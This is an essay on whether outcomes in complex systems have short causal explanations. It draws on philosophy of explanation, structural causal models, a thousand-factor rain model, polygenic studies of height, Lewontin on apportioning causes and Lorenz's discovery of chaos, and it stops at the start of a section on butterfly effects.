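# Whether complex systems have causal explanations: from rain on a farm to automated decisions

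## What a why-question asks, and what counts as an answer

A why-question is a request for the causes of an event or the reasons for it. Many have answers that nobody disputes, such as "the window broke because a ball hit it." They are harder to answer about complex systems, in which many parts act on one another, such as the weather, economies, power grids and large computer programs. When an outcome in such a system depends on thousands of small factors, it is unclear whether "why did it happen?" has a true answer short enough to be useful. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about this, partly because they disagree about what the question means.

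A farmer wants to know why rain fell on his field on Tuesday afternoon. A forecaster could tell him that a cold front came through. She could also mention the damp air that had drifted in from the sea, the ridge near the farm that pushed this air upward until it cooled, the dust on which the droplets formed, and the absence of any dry wind that would have broken up the cloud. If all of this is true, and the field would have stayed dry had any one of these been missing, which one is the reason it rained?

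### All the conditions, or some of them

John Stuart Mill argued in *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), that an event always follows some combination of conditions, and that the real cause is the whole combination. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say the dish killed him, but his death also depended on his constitution, his health that day and perhaps even the state of the air. Mill thought the dish stands out because eating it was an event and the last condition to be met, while the others were states that already existed.

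People follow no rule when they choose which condition to call the cause, and Mill wrote of the "capricious manner" in which they do it. They say that an army was surprised because its sentinel had left his post, which names an absence. They say that a man died because his foot slipped on a ladder, and leave out his weight, which was just as necessary. They can say that a stone sinks in water because the earth attracts it or because it is denser than water, and neither answer has a better claim. A forecaster who tells the farmer that it rained because of the front has named the last condition to arrive. By Mill's standard, her answer is incomplete until she includes all the other conditions.

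"Capricious" is probably too strong a word for how people choose which causes to mention. Cheng and Novick (1991) point out that air-crash investigators will name a failed component, pilot error or wind shear, but are unlikely to name gravity, though no plane would crash without it. Gravity acts equally on flights that land safely, so it doesn't explain how this flight differed. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation to inform work on programs that must explain automated decisions, and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They instead pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and certain biases influence their choice. So causal selection, which means choosing one or a few of an event's many causes to mention, does follow patterns. But these patterns are not evidence that the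 unmentioned conditions contributed less, so Mill's argument still holds on that point.

David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) starts from the same abundance of causes but sets a much looser standard for explanation. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car jointly cause a crash. Each of these has causes of its own, and the chains run backwards, branch and rejoin. Lewis called the whole structure the event's causal history and thought such histories were "infinite or merely enormous". On his account, to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. This can be done by naming one cause, describing the general kind of process at work, or saying what had no part in it. If the farmer suspects the new wind turbines across the valley, for example, "the turbines had nothing to do with it" is explanatory information.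 When one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, Lewis thought they disagreed only about which part of the history is worth pointing to for the purpose at hand, not about what the causes were.

Lewis also argued against Mill's idea of the whole cause. If the full state of the atmosphere at noon was enough to bring rain at four, the full state at nine that morning may well have been enough too. The rain would then have many whole causes, and there would be no special reason to call any one of them *the* cause. Lewis did think a why-question has a complete answer, which he called the whole explanation. This is the strongest true statement about the event's causal history, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey that much.

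Lewis did not find this troubling. He was arguing against Carl Hempel, whose covering-law model had long been the leading theory of explanation. For Hempel, an explanation is ideally a valid argument from laws of nature and particular facts to the conclusion that the event occurred. He compared a causal claim that leaves the laws and conditions vague to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that the treasure is scattered over the sea bed by a shipwreck, so nobody will find all of it, but every coin is still worth having. One of his examples was storms. Their exact laws may be too complicated to discover, but meteorologists know a good deal about the processes that commonly go on in storms and can pass that knowledge on without the laws.

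This makes explaining too easy, since "Water vapour was involved" is true information about the causal history of the farmer's rain. Lewis could answer that this information is stale or too weak, which are among the ways he listed for an act of explaining to go badly. Another is giving the listener more than he can handle, as a recital of every factor would. But the forecaster still has to decide which causes to cite. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik argues that knowing all the causal facts does not settle which of them belong in an explanation. She imagines a girl, Laura, who carries a gene variant that affects how people respond to social stress and can lead them to take up smoking. The variant is a cause of Laura's smoking, but it is a poor answer to why she started, because it leaves out factors such as her age, her home life and any stress she was under.

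### Why this rather than that

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and held that the context fixes which question someone is asking. Much of that context is the contrast, which is the stated or implied alternative in "why this rather than that?" Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, repeat his best-known illustration, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who stresses "Adam" wants to know why he ate it and not somebody else, while someone who stresses "apple" wants to know why he didn't eat something else.

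In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel told the story of a priest who asked the bank robber Willie Sutton in prison why he robbed banks. Sutton replied, "Because that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, say, grocery shops.

The farmer's question splits in the same way. If he means "why on Tuesday rather than Monday?", the front is a good answer, because there was no front on Monday. If he means "why on my field rather than my neighbour's?", the front doesn't explain the difference, because it passed over both. The ridge may explain it, if the air rose over his land and sank over the neighbour's. If he means "why rain rather than snow?", the answer is the temperature of the air. These answers are all short and compatible with one another.

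Van Fraassen wanted context to do much more than choose the alternative. In a story he wrote, a guest asks why a tower on his host's estate casts such a long shadow over the terrace. The host cites the tower's height, the position of the sun and the straight path of light. Later a housemaid tells the guest that the host built the tower that high so that its shadow would reach the terrace where he had once declared his love. In her account, the shadow explains the tower's height. Philosophers ordinarily insist that a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and never the reverse, but the story suggests that even this can depend on what someone wants to know. A critic could reply that the host's plan, which came before both the tower and its shadow, explains the tower's height in the maid's version. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that unless van Fraassen limits what may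 count as relevant to a question, "anything goes" as an explanation. The objection seems right. A forecaster who answers the farmer by reading him his horoscope has not explained the rain, however much the farmer wanted to hear about the stars, because the stars did not affect the rain.

We therefore need a rule that ties the contrast to causes. Lewis proposed that an answer should cite a cause of what happened that would not also have been a cause of the alternatives. His example is why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and his answer is that Monash University invited him. The invitation helped cause his trip to Melbourne and presumably would not have helped cause a trip anywhere else. His liking for good friends and good philosophy was also a cause, but it doesn't answer the question because it would have been a cause of the other trips too.

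Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, showed that this rule is too permissive. Smith and Jones both have untreated syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a late effect of the disease on the brain. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, so it passes Lewis's test. Yet it doesn't explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, because Jones had syphilis too. Lipton's own rule requires an actual difference between the two cases. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case where the second did not happen. In his example of a famine in India, drought explains why famine struck this year rather than in other years, if the other years had rain. The government's failure to stock food explains why famine struck India rather than other countries, if they had the drought too but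 kept reserves.

The rule resembles a controlled experiment, and Lipton took it from Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for a single circumstance. He acknowledged that it is not always clear what "corresponding" means, and that some questions have no second case, as when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. He also acknowledged that two real cases will seldom have just one causal difference between them. There may be several, some reinforcing and some opposing each other, and Lipton left open what an explainer should then say. This last difficulty is the main one for the farmer. His field and his neighbour's differ in slope, soil, tree cover and the exact air above them at every moment of the afternoon, and if a thousand such differences each had a small effect, the rule gives the forecaster no way to decide where to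 stop listing them.

Chance sets a different limit, which Lewis pointed out. An atom of radon-222 has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within the next 3.825 days. Suppose one decays. A physicist can describe how it came to be there and what made it unstable, and this answers the plain question of why it decayed. But nothing in that history would have been different if the atom had stayed whole, so "why did it decay rather than not?" has no answer. If the exact position of a shower turned on chance in this strict sense, the farmer could learn why it rained and never why it rained on him rather than next door. (Being hard to predict is not the same as being chancy, and a shower can easily be the one without the other.)

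Some outcomes hardly depend on detail. Potochnik asks why the coffee on her desk is at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. The answer is that the room is at 70 degrees and the cup has been there for hours. This answer can omit how hot the coffee was to begin with and how the heat escaped, because the coffee would have ended up at 70 degrees anyway. She contrasts this with phenomena that "depend essentially on myriad factors", where a slight change in any factor alters the result a good deal. For those, she allows, tracing the specific process may be the only explanation possible. Rain could be either kind of case, depending on the question. Why one side of a ridge is wetter than the other over thirty years looks like the coffee question, but why rain fell on one field on one Tuesday may depend on many details.

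### Dependence, intervention and the but-for test

All of this relies on claims about what would have happened otherwise. Lipton thought the neighbour is often just a stand-in, because the farmer would really like to compare his own field on Tuesday with the same field on a Tuesday when it stayed dry. The farmer is looking for what philosophers call counterfactual dependence. B depends on A in this sense if B would not have happened without A, with everything else held fixed except what A itself brings about.

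A structural causal model makes such claims exact. It consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model set some of the variables, and for each remaining variable an equation states how the others fix its value. In the smallest useful version for the farmer, $W$ is 1 if a damp wind blows from the sea and 0 if it does not, and $R$ is 1 if rain wets the field and 0 if it does not. Let $U$ stand for whatever happens far out at sea. The equations are

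$$W = U, \qquad R = W.$$

On Tuesday $U$ was 1, so $W$ was 1 and the field got wet. An intervention is a change imposed from outside on one variable, and we compute its effect by replacing that variable's equation with a fixed value. If we replace $W = U$ with $W = 0$ and leave the other equation alone, $R$ is 0, so whether the field got wet depended on the wind. If we instead intervene on $R$ by stretching a tarpaulin over the field, $R$ is 0 but $W$ is still 1, because keeping the ground dry does not turn the wind. The equation $R = W$ looks symmetrical, but these interventions show that $W$ causes $R$ and not the reverse.

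Once we have a model, the obvious way to look for causes is the but-for test. A factor is a but-for cause if its absence alone would have changed the outcome, and the sea wind passes this test. But the test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2005) describes two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version the fire needs both matches, so each is a but-for cause. In another, either match is enough to burn the whole forest, so removing only one would not save it. By the but-for test, neither match caused the fire, which is absurd. The farmer would have the same problem if two rain clouds had crossed his field that afternoon, each with enough water to soak it.

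Halpern and Pearl repair the test by letting the other variables take values they did not actually have. Suppose the second arsonist had kept his match in his pocket. With that held fixed, there is a fire with the first match and none without it. So the first match was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second. More generally, A caused B if both happened and there is some permitted way of setting other things under which B would have occurred with A and not without it. The full definition restricts which settings are permitted and removes irrelevant additions from the cause, so "the match and a sneeze" does not count as a cause of the fire.

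The repaired test has a drawback in complex systems, because it counts so many factors as causes. Mill had already remarked that a chairman's casting vote contributes no more to a result than any other vote in favour. Suppose all eleven members of a committee vote yes. No single vote passes the but-for test. But if we set five of the other votes to no, any given yes vote becomes decisive, so the repaired test counts all eleven as causes. That seems correct, but it doesn't much help someone who wanted a short answer. The same reasoning would count a great many small factors as causes of the farmer's rain, without ranking them.

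Halpern and Pearl keep explanations short by leaving out what the questioner already knows. They define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the questioner doesn't know for certain and that would be a cause if it were true. Suppose someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. If they know he worked with asbestos for years, they need to hear how the fibres cause the disease, but if they already know that asbestos causes lung cancer, they need to hear about his job. This makes answers much shorter in ordinary conversation, but it shortens the farmer's answer less, because he knows almost nothing about the atmosphere on Tuesday. Harding and colleagues also object that good explanations often cite events the listener already knew about, and that longer explanations are often better.

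### "What does A do?" and "why did B happen?"

Statisticians have mostly avoided the farmer's question and put a different one in its place. Gelman and Imbens (2013), in *Why ask Why?*, distinguish forward causal questions, which ask what happens if we do something, from reverse causal questions, which ask what caused something. How much would a $100 donation change a challenger's expected share of the vote? That is a forward question, and it has a definite answer even if the answer is hard to find. If $y$ is the outcome, $T$ records whether the treatment was given and $x$ is the background, the effect is

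$$y(T=1, x) - y(T=0, x).$$

"Why do incumbents in Congress raise so much more money than challengers?" is a reverse question. Donors may like to back a winner, want favours, know the incumbent's name, or think incumbents are better politicians, and all of these could be partly true at once. Gelman and Imbens write that a reverse question does not in general have a well-defined answer, even for someone who has all possible data.

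They still see a use for why-questions. Such a question, they argue, marks a place where the facts don't fit the asker's model, and it leads the asker to look for variables that the model lacks. When a map shows an unexpected number of cancers in one town, the search may turn up a poison, some other way in which the residents differ from people elsewhere, or only chance, since among very many towns a few will have high counts by luck. One researcher who asks why taller people earn more may arrive at childhood nutrition and another at adult health, and both may be right.

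For the farmer, this means that "why did it rain?" expresses surprise, perhaps because July is usually dry. "How much of Tuesday's rain would have fallen without the ridge?" is a forward question, even though it concerns the past, because it is about the effect of a named factor. Gelman and Imbens classify questions about past events this way. Lipton's rule fits the idea that a why-question expresses surprise, because the questioner's contrast is often what he expected to see. Gelman and Imbens deny that the data determine a single list of causes as the answer. Lewis could agree and still hold that the rain has a definite causal history, and that the farmer hasn't said which part of it he wants to know about. Whether a question with many correct partial answers has an answer is partly a matter of definition, but we have to find out case by case how short and how accurate those partial answers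 can be.

Four claims about the farmer's question are worth testing on real cases.

- There is no fact about why it rained. Gelman and Imbens come nearest to this, though they would defend the forward questions. The claim is in trouble if people who agree on the contrast and on the workings of the system are then bound to agree on the answer.
- There is a fact about why it rained, but it is too long to state. This is Mill's whole cause, or Lewis's whole explanation, taken as the only proper answer. It loses its force wherever most of the detail could have been different without changing the outcome, as with the coffee.
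- Short true answers exist once someone fixes a contrast. Lipton's rule supports this when one difference separates the two cases. It is in doubt when hundreds do.
- A few causes nearly always dominate. This claim is about the sizes of effects, and no definition of explanation can establish it. Miller's finding that people name one or two causes is poor evidence for it, since they might do that whether or not one or two causes had done most of the work.

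## Why it rained on one farm: many small causes and the choice of contrast

Asking why a complex system produced one particular outcome is like asking why it rained on one farm. A meteorologist with unlimited time could trace the rain's causes, but there may be thousands of them and none may stand out. The technology writer David Weinberger gives a similar example in KMWorld's *Approximately causal*. Physical causes determine where every scrap of confetti lands during New York's Thanksgiving parade, but they include things as slight as the breath of nearby children, and nobody could monitor them all. In KMWorld's *The search for explanations*, he imagines a diagnostic program that uses thousands of variables to put someone's risk of a heart attack at 73 per cent. Changing any one variable might barely move that figure, so there may be no dominant but-for cause to report.

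### A thousand small factors

Suppose a thousand factors bear on whether it rains on the farm this afternoon. Each one either pushes towards rain and counts as $+1$, or pushes against it and counts as $-1$. If $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$, it rains when

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{1000} > 0.$$

Today 505 factors are favourable and 495 are not, so $S = 505 - 495 = 10$ and it rains. Factors in real weather don't have fixed weights as they do in this model, because they act on one another and the atmosphere magnifies small differences over days. But we know every factor in the model and exactly how they combine, so we can ask whether that is enough to say why it rained.

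The but-for test finds no cause at all. Reversing one favourable factor lowers $S$ by 2, to 8, and it still rains. Reversing four leaves $S$ at 2. Only with the fifth does $S$ reach 0, and then the field stays dry. So the shortest true answers of the form "it rained because of these factors, and would not have rained if they had all gone the other way" name five factors each. Any five of the 505 will do, which makes the number of such answers

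$$\binom{505}{5} = 268{,}318{,}178{,}226 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{11}.$$

A forecaster who read them out at one per second would need about 8,500 years. Two forecasters could also give the farmer lists with no factor in common, and both would be correct. The problem is that there are too many equally good short answers, each of which states a fact, although this is probably the best argument that the rain has no real explanation.

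Perhaps we could rank the factors instead. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure called the degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the smallest number of changes, including the factor itself, that makes the factor decisive. To make one favourable factor decisive we must first reverse four others, which brings $S$ down to 2. Reversing the factor itself then stops the rain. That is five changes, so each of the 505 has responsibility $1/5$, and each of the 495 unfavourable factors has none. (In the committee of eleven that voted unanimously, five other votes must change before any given vote is decisive, so each member's responsibility is $1/6$.)

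These numbers measure how narrow the result was. They are not shares of the rain, since 505 factors at $1/5$ each add up to 101 rather than 1. If only 501 factors had been favourable, $S$ would have been 2, and all 501 would have been but-for causes with responsibility 1. If all thousand had been favourable, each would have had responsibility $1/500$. When coin tosses set the factors, $S = 2$ on about one rainy day in twenty. The favourable factors are all but-for causes on those days only, although the rain is just as heavy on other rainy days.

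Cheng and Novick's account of how people select causes uses a different measure, which compares the probability of the effect when a factor is present with its probability when the factor is absent. If coin tosses again set the factors, the chance of rain is 50 per cent when a given factor is favourable and about 47.5 per cent when it is not. The difference is about 2.5 percentage points for each of the thousand factors. Any measure based on what the factors do must score two favourable factors equally, because swapping them changes nothing else in the model.

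More knowledge would not help either. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a demon that could work out the whole past and future from the complete state of the universe at one moment. Weinberger (2018) observes that this demon's explanations would be the same as its predictions, except that they would be about the past. Its explanation of the rain on the farm would be the list of all thousand values, which we already have. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example, the program AlphaGo, which beat human champions at the board game Go. Its engineers can record every parameter and intermediate state, but it is still hard to say why the program chose a particular move.

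### The neighbour's field and yesterday's weather

Now suppose the farmer asks why it rained on his field and not on his neighbour's. The two fields agree on 990 of the thousand factors. Of the ten on which they differ, eight are favourable on the farmer's side and two on the neighbour's. Each of the eight makes the neighbour's sum lower by 2, and each of the two makes it higher by 2, so the neighbour has

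$$S = 10 - 16 + 4 = -2$$

and his field stays dry.

Lipton's rule requires an answer to cite a difference between the two cases, which excludes the 990 shared factors, however much they contributed. The farmer's field would have stayed dry if any five of the eight favourable differences had gone as they did next door. There are $\binom{8}{5} = 56$ ways to choose those five, so the contrast reduces the number of minimal answers from 268 billion to 56. We don't need to choose among the 56, because we can give the full explanation by saying that eight differences favoured the farmer's field, two favoured the field next door, and the eight outweighed the two.

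The farmer might instead have meant "what would it have taken for my neighbour to get rain as well?" The neighbour's sum is $-2$. Reversing one unfavourable factor raises it to 0, which is still too low for rain, but reversing two raises it to 2. Any two of the eight unfavourable factors would be enough, so there are 28 minimal answers of two factors each. The fields and the afternoon are the same as before, but these answers are shorter because the neighbour only just missed the rain.

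The answer depends heavily on which field the farm is compared with. A sceptic could call this cheating, since the farmer's original question did not mention a neighbour. A second neighbour, on the other side, would differ from the farm in some other set of factors and so produce a different answer, but the two answers would not conflict, because they are about different pairs of fields. A field fifty miles away might differ in 480 factors, so comparing the farm with it would help the farmer very little.

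The front is still the easy answer to "Why today and not yesterday?", even though much else changes overnight. In the model, suppose the front turned sixty factors from $-1$ to $+1$ and nothing else changed. Yesterday's sum was then $10 - 120 = -110$. Today's sum would also have been $-110$ without the front, so the front is a but-for cause by a wide margin.

If we look only at the thousand factors, this contrast is worse than the one with the neighbour. Sixty factors differ, and any five of them would have been enough to stop the rain, so there are about 5.5 million minimal answers. The answer is short only because a single earlier event set all sixty, and we have a word for that event. Likewise, if the ridge is responsible for all eight of the farmer's advantages over the neighbour, "the ridge" is a complete answer. If the eight are unrelated, the best anyone can do is list them. So a short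 answer needs a contrast, and either very few differences or a common source behind them.

### One large factor among the small ones

So far, the factors have all been the same size. Suppose there is also a large factor, worth $+100$, and only 455 of the thousand small ones are favourable. The small ones then sum to $455 - 545 = -90$, the total is again 10, and it rains. Without the large factor, the total would be $-90$ and it would not have rained. The large factor is therefore decisive on its own, so its responsibility is 1, and "it rained because of the large factor" is the only minimal answer with one item.

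The small factors still have influence. Reversing any five of the 455 favourable ones would also bring the total to 0, so there are about $1.6 \times 10^{11}$ other minimal answers, and each small favourable factor still has responsibility $1/5$. The large factor supplies only 100 of the 555 units that pushed towards rain, or 18 per cent. It counts as the cause because it is much bigger than any other single factor and because the others fell well short of producing rain without it. If the small factors had summed to 20, it would have rained even without the large factor, which would then have failed the but-for test despite being just as large.

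Still, the forecaster can now ignore the small factors and hardly ever be wrong about whether it will rain. If coin tosses set the small factors, their sum is usually close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 32, so a factor of $+100$ brings rain on all but about one day in a thousand. So whether why-questions about complex systems have good short answers depends partly on how the sizes of real causes vary.

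### The case for a few large causes

John Wentworth argues in *the epsilon fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that most of the world resembles the version with the large factor. He starts with a beginner who makes the first step of a slow computer program ten times faster, which cuts the running time only from 100 seconds to 99.7. If the second step takes 95 per cent of the time, perfecting everything else can never save more than 5 per cent, so programmers learn to time each part before changing anything. To extend the point beyond programs, Wentworth appeals to the 80/20 rule, a rule of thumb that 20 per cent of the causes account for 80 per cent of an effect.

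In *Some epistemological conundrums* (2024), the blogger tailcalled asks why people want "the" cause of something when the standard statistical frameworks treat causation as a function from many inputs to an output, with no input singled out. One reader, Noosphere89, replied that people want a single cause because a world of single causes would make their lives easier, and perhaps because working memory is limited. On that view, people's preference for a single cause is not evidence that the weather has one.

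tailcalled's *Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals* offers a rival explanation, that the habit reflects how causes combine. Some causes add, as when a cup of tea and a fireplace each warm a cold person independently. Others multiply, as when a business needs both a capable founder and an opening in the market, and has little chance if either is almost entirely missing. Multiplication produces outcomes that differ by orders of magnitude. Many germs circulate with little effect until one starts spreading more easily between people and grows into an epidemic. The epidemic's effects, such as missed work, then add to the effects of everything else. If causes grow by multiplying and their effects add, the few that have grown huge should far outweigh the others.

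The 80/20 rule alone does not imply that a few causes account for most of an effect. Suppose each of a thousand causes has a size that is the product of ten influences, each of which either doubles it or halves it with equal probability. The sizes can then range from about a thousandth to about a thousand. On average, the largest 17 per cent of the causes make up about 88 per cent of the total, so the 80/20 rule holds. But 17 per cent of a thousand is 170 causes, which is still too many for a forecaster to read to a farmer, and a cause of the largest possible size would make up only about 11 per cent of the total. To get down to a few causes, the rule would also have to hold within the top 20 per cent, and again within the top 20 per cent of those. The largest eight causes in a thousand would then account for just over half of the total. Some quantities may well be that lopsided.

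Wentworth's main example from outside computing has a similar weakness. He wrote that practically all of the past decade's fall in carbon emissions from American electricity came from the switch from coal to natural gas, and predicted that one approach would do far more than all the others combined. A reader cited US Energy Information Administration figures for 2005 to 2017, when those emissions fell by 28 per cent, and attributed about half of the fall to shifts between fossil fuels. Wentworth replied that 20 per cent of causes can be more than one cause. That is fair, but he thereby gives up the more striking claim that a single cause dominates. Half is a large share for one cause, but an explanation that named only that cause would be incomplete.

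Engineers who look for the origin of a fault often build the assumption of a few large causes into their methods. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) sets it out in a formula. In normal running, a vector $x$ of measurements obeys $x = Ax + n$, where the matrix $A$ holds the direct effects of the variables on one another and $n$ is noise. When something goes wrong, the same equation gains one term,

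$$\tilde{x} = A\tilde{x} + n + \Delta,$$

and $\Delta$ is zero except at a few places, which are the root causes. A disturbance at one place can upset every measurement, because $A$ passes it on, and the task is to work back to where it entered. This is a sensible model of a machine that usually works. It cannot be evidence that faults have few causes, because it starts from that assumption.

Could ordinary statistics be hiding the large causes from us? In *Information-orientation is in tension with magnitude-orientation*, tailcalled argues that they do. Suppose that $N$ cases each exceed the normal level $X$ by an amount $\beta$, and that random fluctuations multiply the measurements. The total extra effect is $\beta N$. The strength of the statistical signal, however, grows roughly as

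$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{X}\right)\sqrt{N}.$$

One unit is the amount of data a single computer normally sends. If ten thousand computers each send 10 per cent more than normal, they add a thousand units in total, and the formula gives a signal of 9.5. If one broken computer sends ten thousand units too many, it adds ten times as much, but the signal is lower, at 9.2. An analyst who looks for the clearest signals will therefore find many common, trivial factors before finding the rare one that matters.

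I don't think this settles much by itself, because a method that misses large causes will produce a long list of small ones whether or not large ones exist.

 But it does say where to look, which is among the individual cases that the small factors fail to predict.

### Human height

Researchers have looked there in the case of human height, which Wentworth himself names as an exception to his rule. He offers a test for spotting such exceptions: when many small causes add up, the results usually follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as adult heights roughly do. (The test is little use to the farmer. Most days are dry and a few are very wet, which is no bell curve, but a bell-shaped sum like $S$ would look the same if all its negative values counted as "no rain".)

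*Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* recounts that the first three genome-wide studies of height covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 places in the genome linked to height, which together explained about 5 per cent of its variation. The largest study so far, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), combined data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 common variants, places where people often differ by a single letter of DNA. The variants cluster in 7,209 segments that cover about 21 per cent of the genome. They account for 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry and 10 to 20 per cent among others. In the European group, the average variant explains about 0.003 per cent of the variation.

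This is close to the model with a thousand equal factors, and a hundredfold increase in data has lengthened the list of causes without revealing a dominant one. But height is an extreme case. Yengo and colleagues note that researchers have found more associations with common genetic variants for height than for any other human trait. Height therefore shows that some outcomes have thousands of small causes, but it is little evidence of how typical such outcomes are.

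Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues (2018), in *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height*, studied the height of Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player who is 2.29 metres tall and has no known medical condition. They added up the estimated effects of 2,910 variants and compared his score with those of 1,020 other people. His score was the highest, at 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. He carried two copies of a height-increasing variant at 465 places and two copies of a height-reducing one at only 267. As with the five factors on the farm, no particular variants were needed, and many different sets would have put him at the top. When the researchers drew 750 of the 2,910 variants at random, he still ranked first in at least three out of four draws.

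The score explains much less of Bradley's height than his rank suggests. He is 52 centimetres taller than the average American man, and the researchers estimate that his variants predict about one centimetre of that. This estimate may be poor, because their score did not correlate significantly with height among the 407 comparison subjects whose heights they knew. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* (Hawkes, Yengo and colleagues, 2023) used a better score and found that one standard deviation of score went with 0.56 standard deviations of height among 158,951 British volunteers. At that rate, Bradley's score, 4.2 standard deviations above average, would predict about 14 centimetres of his extra height. Most of the difference would still be unexplained, and could be due to rare variants, his environment, or genes whose combined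 effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

Hawkes and colleagues were mainly interested in people whose height the small factors fail to predict. They found 244 such people, 150 of them far shorter than their common variants implied and 94 far taller. They checked six genes in which a single damaging mutation is known to cause short stature. The odds of carrying such a mutation were 78 times as high among the 150 as among people whose height matched the prediction. These mutations are so rare that most of the 150 may still not have one. But for those who do, the mutation may be enough to answer "why is this person so short?" The equivalent result for the tall group was too imprecise to be of much use.

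An earlier study had found a similar difference between short and tall people. In *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails*, Chan and colleagues examined 1,214 people from the tallest and shortest 1.5 per cent or so of about 78,000. Among the very tall, common variants favoured height as much as the researchers expected from adding up small effects. Among the very short, common variants favoured shortness less than expected, so something else must have made some of them short. One plausible reason is that a single fault can stunt growth more easily than a single change can add to it. Because the sizes of the causes can differ between people in the same population, a geneticist who knows that thousands of variants influence height still has to examine the individual before saying whether one cause or thousands produced that person's unusual height.

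### Whether causes have shares

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in the 1970s that there is often no answer to the question of what percentage of an outcome each cause produced. *Diversity and its causes* recounts that he first took up the matter in reply to Arthur Jensen, who had attributed a difference in IQ between Black and white people to genes. He then widened his criticism to statistical methods that divide variation into a genetic and an environmental part. Lewontin wrote that the size of each part depends on "the actual distribution of genotypes and environments in the particular population sampled." The same genes, working in the same way, can therefore account for a large share of the variation in one population and a small share in another.

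*A perspective on interaction effects in genetic association studies* gives a numerical example in which a gene variant and an environmental exposure have an effect only in people who have both. If 30 per cent of people carry the variant and 70 per cent have the exposure, the standard calculation attributes 2.56 per cent of the variation in the outcome to the variant, 0.47 per cent to the exposure and 1.10 per cent to their interaction. The variant seems to matter five times as much as the exposure, although neither has any effect without the other. If 70 per cent carried the variant and 30 per cent had the exposure, the variant's and exposure's figures would swap, because the calculation attributes more of the variation to whichever factor is rarer.

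The farmer meets the same problem if damp air and lift over the ridge multiply. If the rainfall in millimetres is the dampness times the lift, and today's values are 4 and 5, then 20 millimetres fall. There would be no rain if either factor were zero, so each accounts for all 20 millimetres and the shares add up to 200 per cent. A contrast helps, but it does not always settle the shares. If yesterday's values were 2 and 3, yesterday's rainfall was 6 millimetres, which leaves 14 extra millimetres to explain. Raising the dampness first adds 6 of them, and then raising the lift adds 8. In the opposite order, the lift adds 4 and the dampness adds 10. Nothing about the weather favours either order. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the two orders to give 8 for dampness and 6 for lift, but that is a convention for dividing their joint effect.

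In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober showed that shares of causal responsibility do make sense in some systems. He asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, a question that makes sense in classical physics. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical one. Neither force changes the other, and the two add. If gravity pulls a particle with 2 units of force and electricity pulls it the same way with 6, electricity supplies three quarters of the acceleration. We can work this out from the particle and the laws, without surveying a population of other particles.

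The thousand-factor model passes Sober's test for the sum $S$, since each factor adds its own $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the others do. It fails the test for the rain itself. Rain falls exactly when $S$ is above 0, so the effect of one factor on whether it rains depends on the sum of the others. Even in a model this simple, each factor makes an exact contribution to $S$ but has no exact share in causing the rain.

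Some of the dispute over Lewontin's argument comes from people answering different questions. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, distinguishes two questions within "why do some people develop depression while others do not?" One is what mechanism produces depression in a person, and the other is what accounts for the differences between people. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, traces the disagreement between Lewontin and Neven Sesardic, a philosopher on the opposing side, to different concepts of genetic causation. In the farmer's case, the mechanism that produces rain needs both dampness and lift. But if every afternoon in July is equally damp, lift accounts for all the difference between the wet afternoons and the dry ones. The forward question, how much of Tuesday's rain would have fallen without the ridge, still has a definite answer even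 where it makes no sense to assign percentages of the rain to the ridge and the damp air.

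## Whether a butterfly can cause a tornado

Unlike the thousand-factor model of the farm, the real atmosphere can magnify a small difference until it changes the weather across a continent. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered this by accident around 1960 (accounts range from 1959 to 1961). He had programmed an early computer with a dozen equations that crudely represented the atmosphere, and he restarted a simulation from its midpoint by typing in numbers from an old printout. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Chaos* (1994), he returned an hour later to find about two months of simulated weather, which began like the earlier run but ended up looking nothing like it. The computer calculated with six digits but printed only three. *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think* (Campbell, 2025) reports that one of the values was 0.506127, so Lorenz had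 typed 0.506.

That is an error of about one part in 4,000. If an error that small doubles every three days, it becomes as large as the quantity itself after 12 doublings, or 36 days. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. This defining property of chaotic systems is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

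### Two butterfly effects

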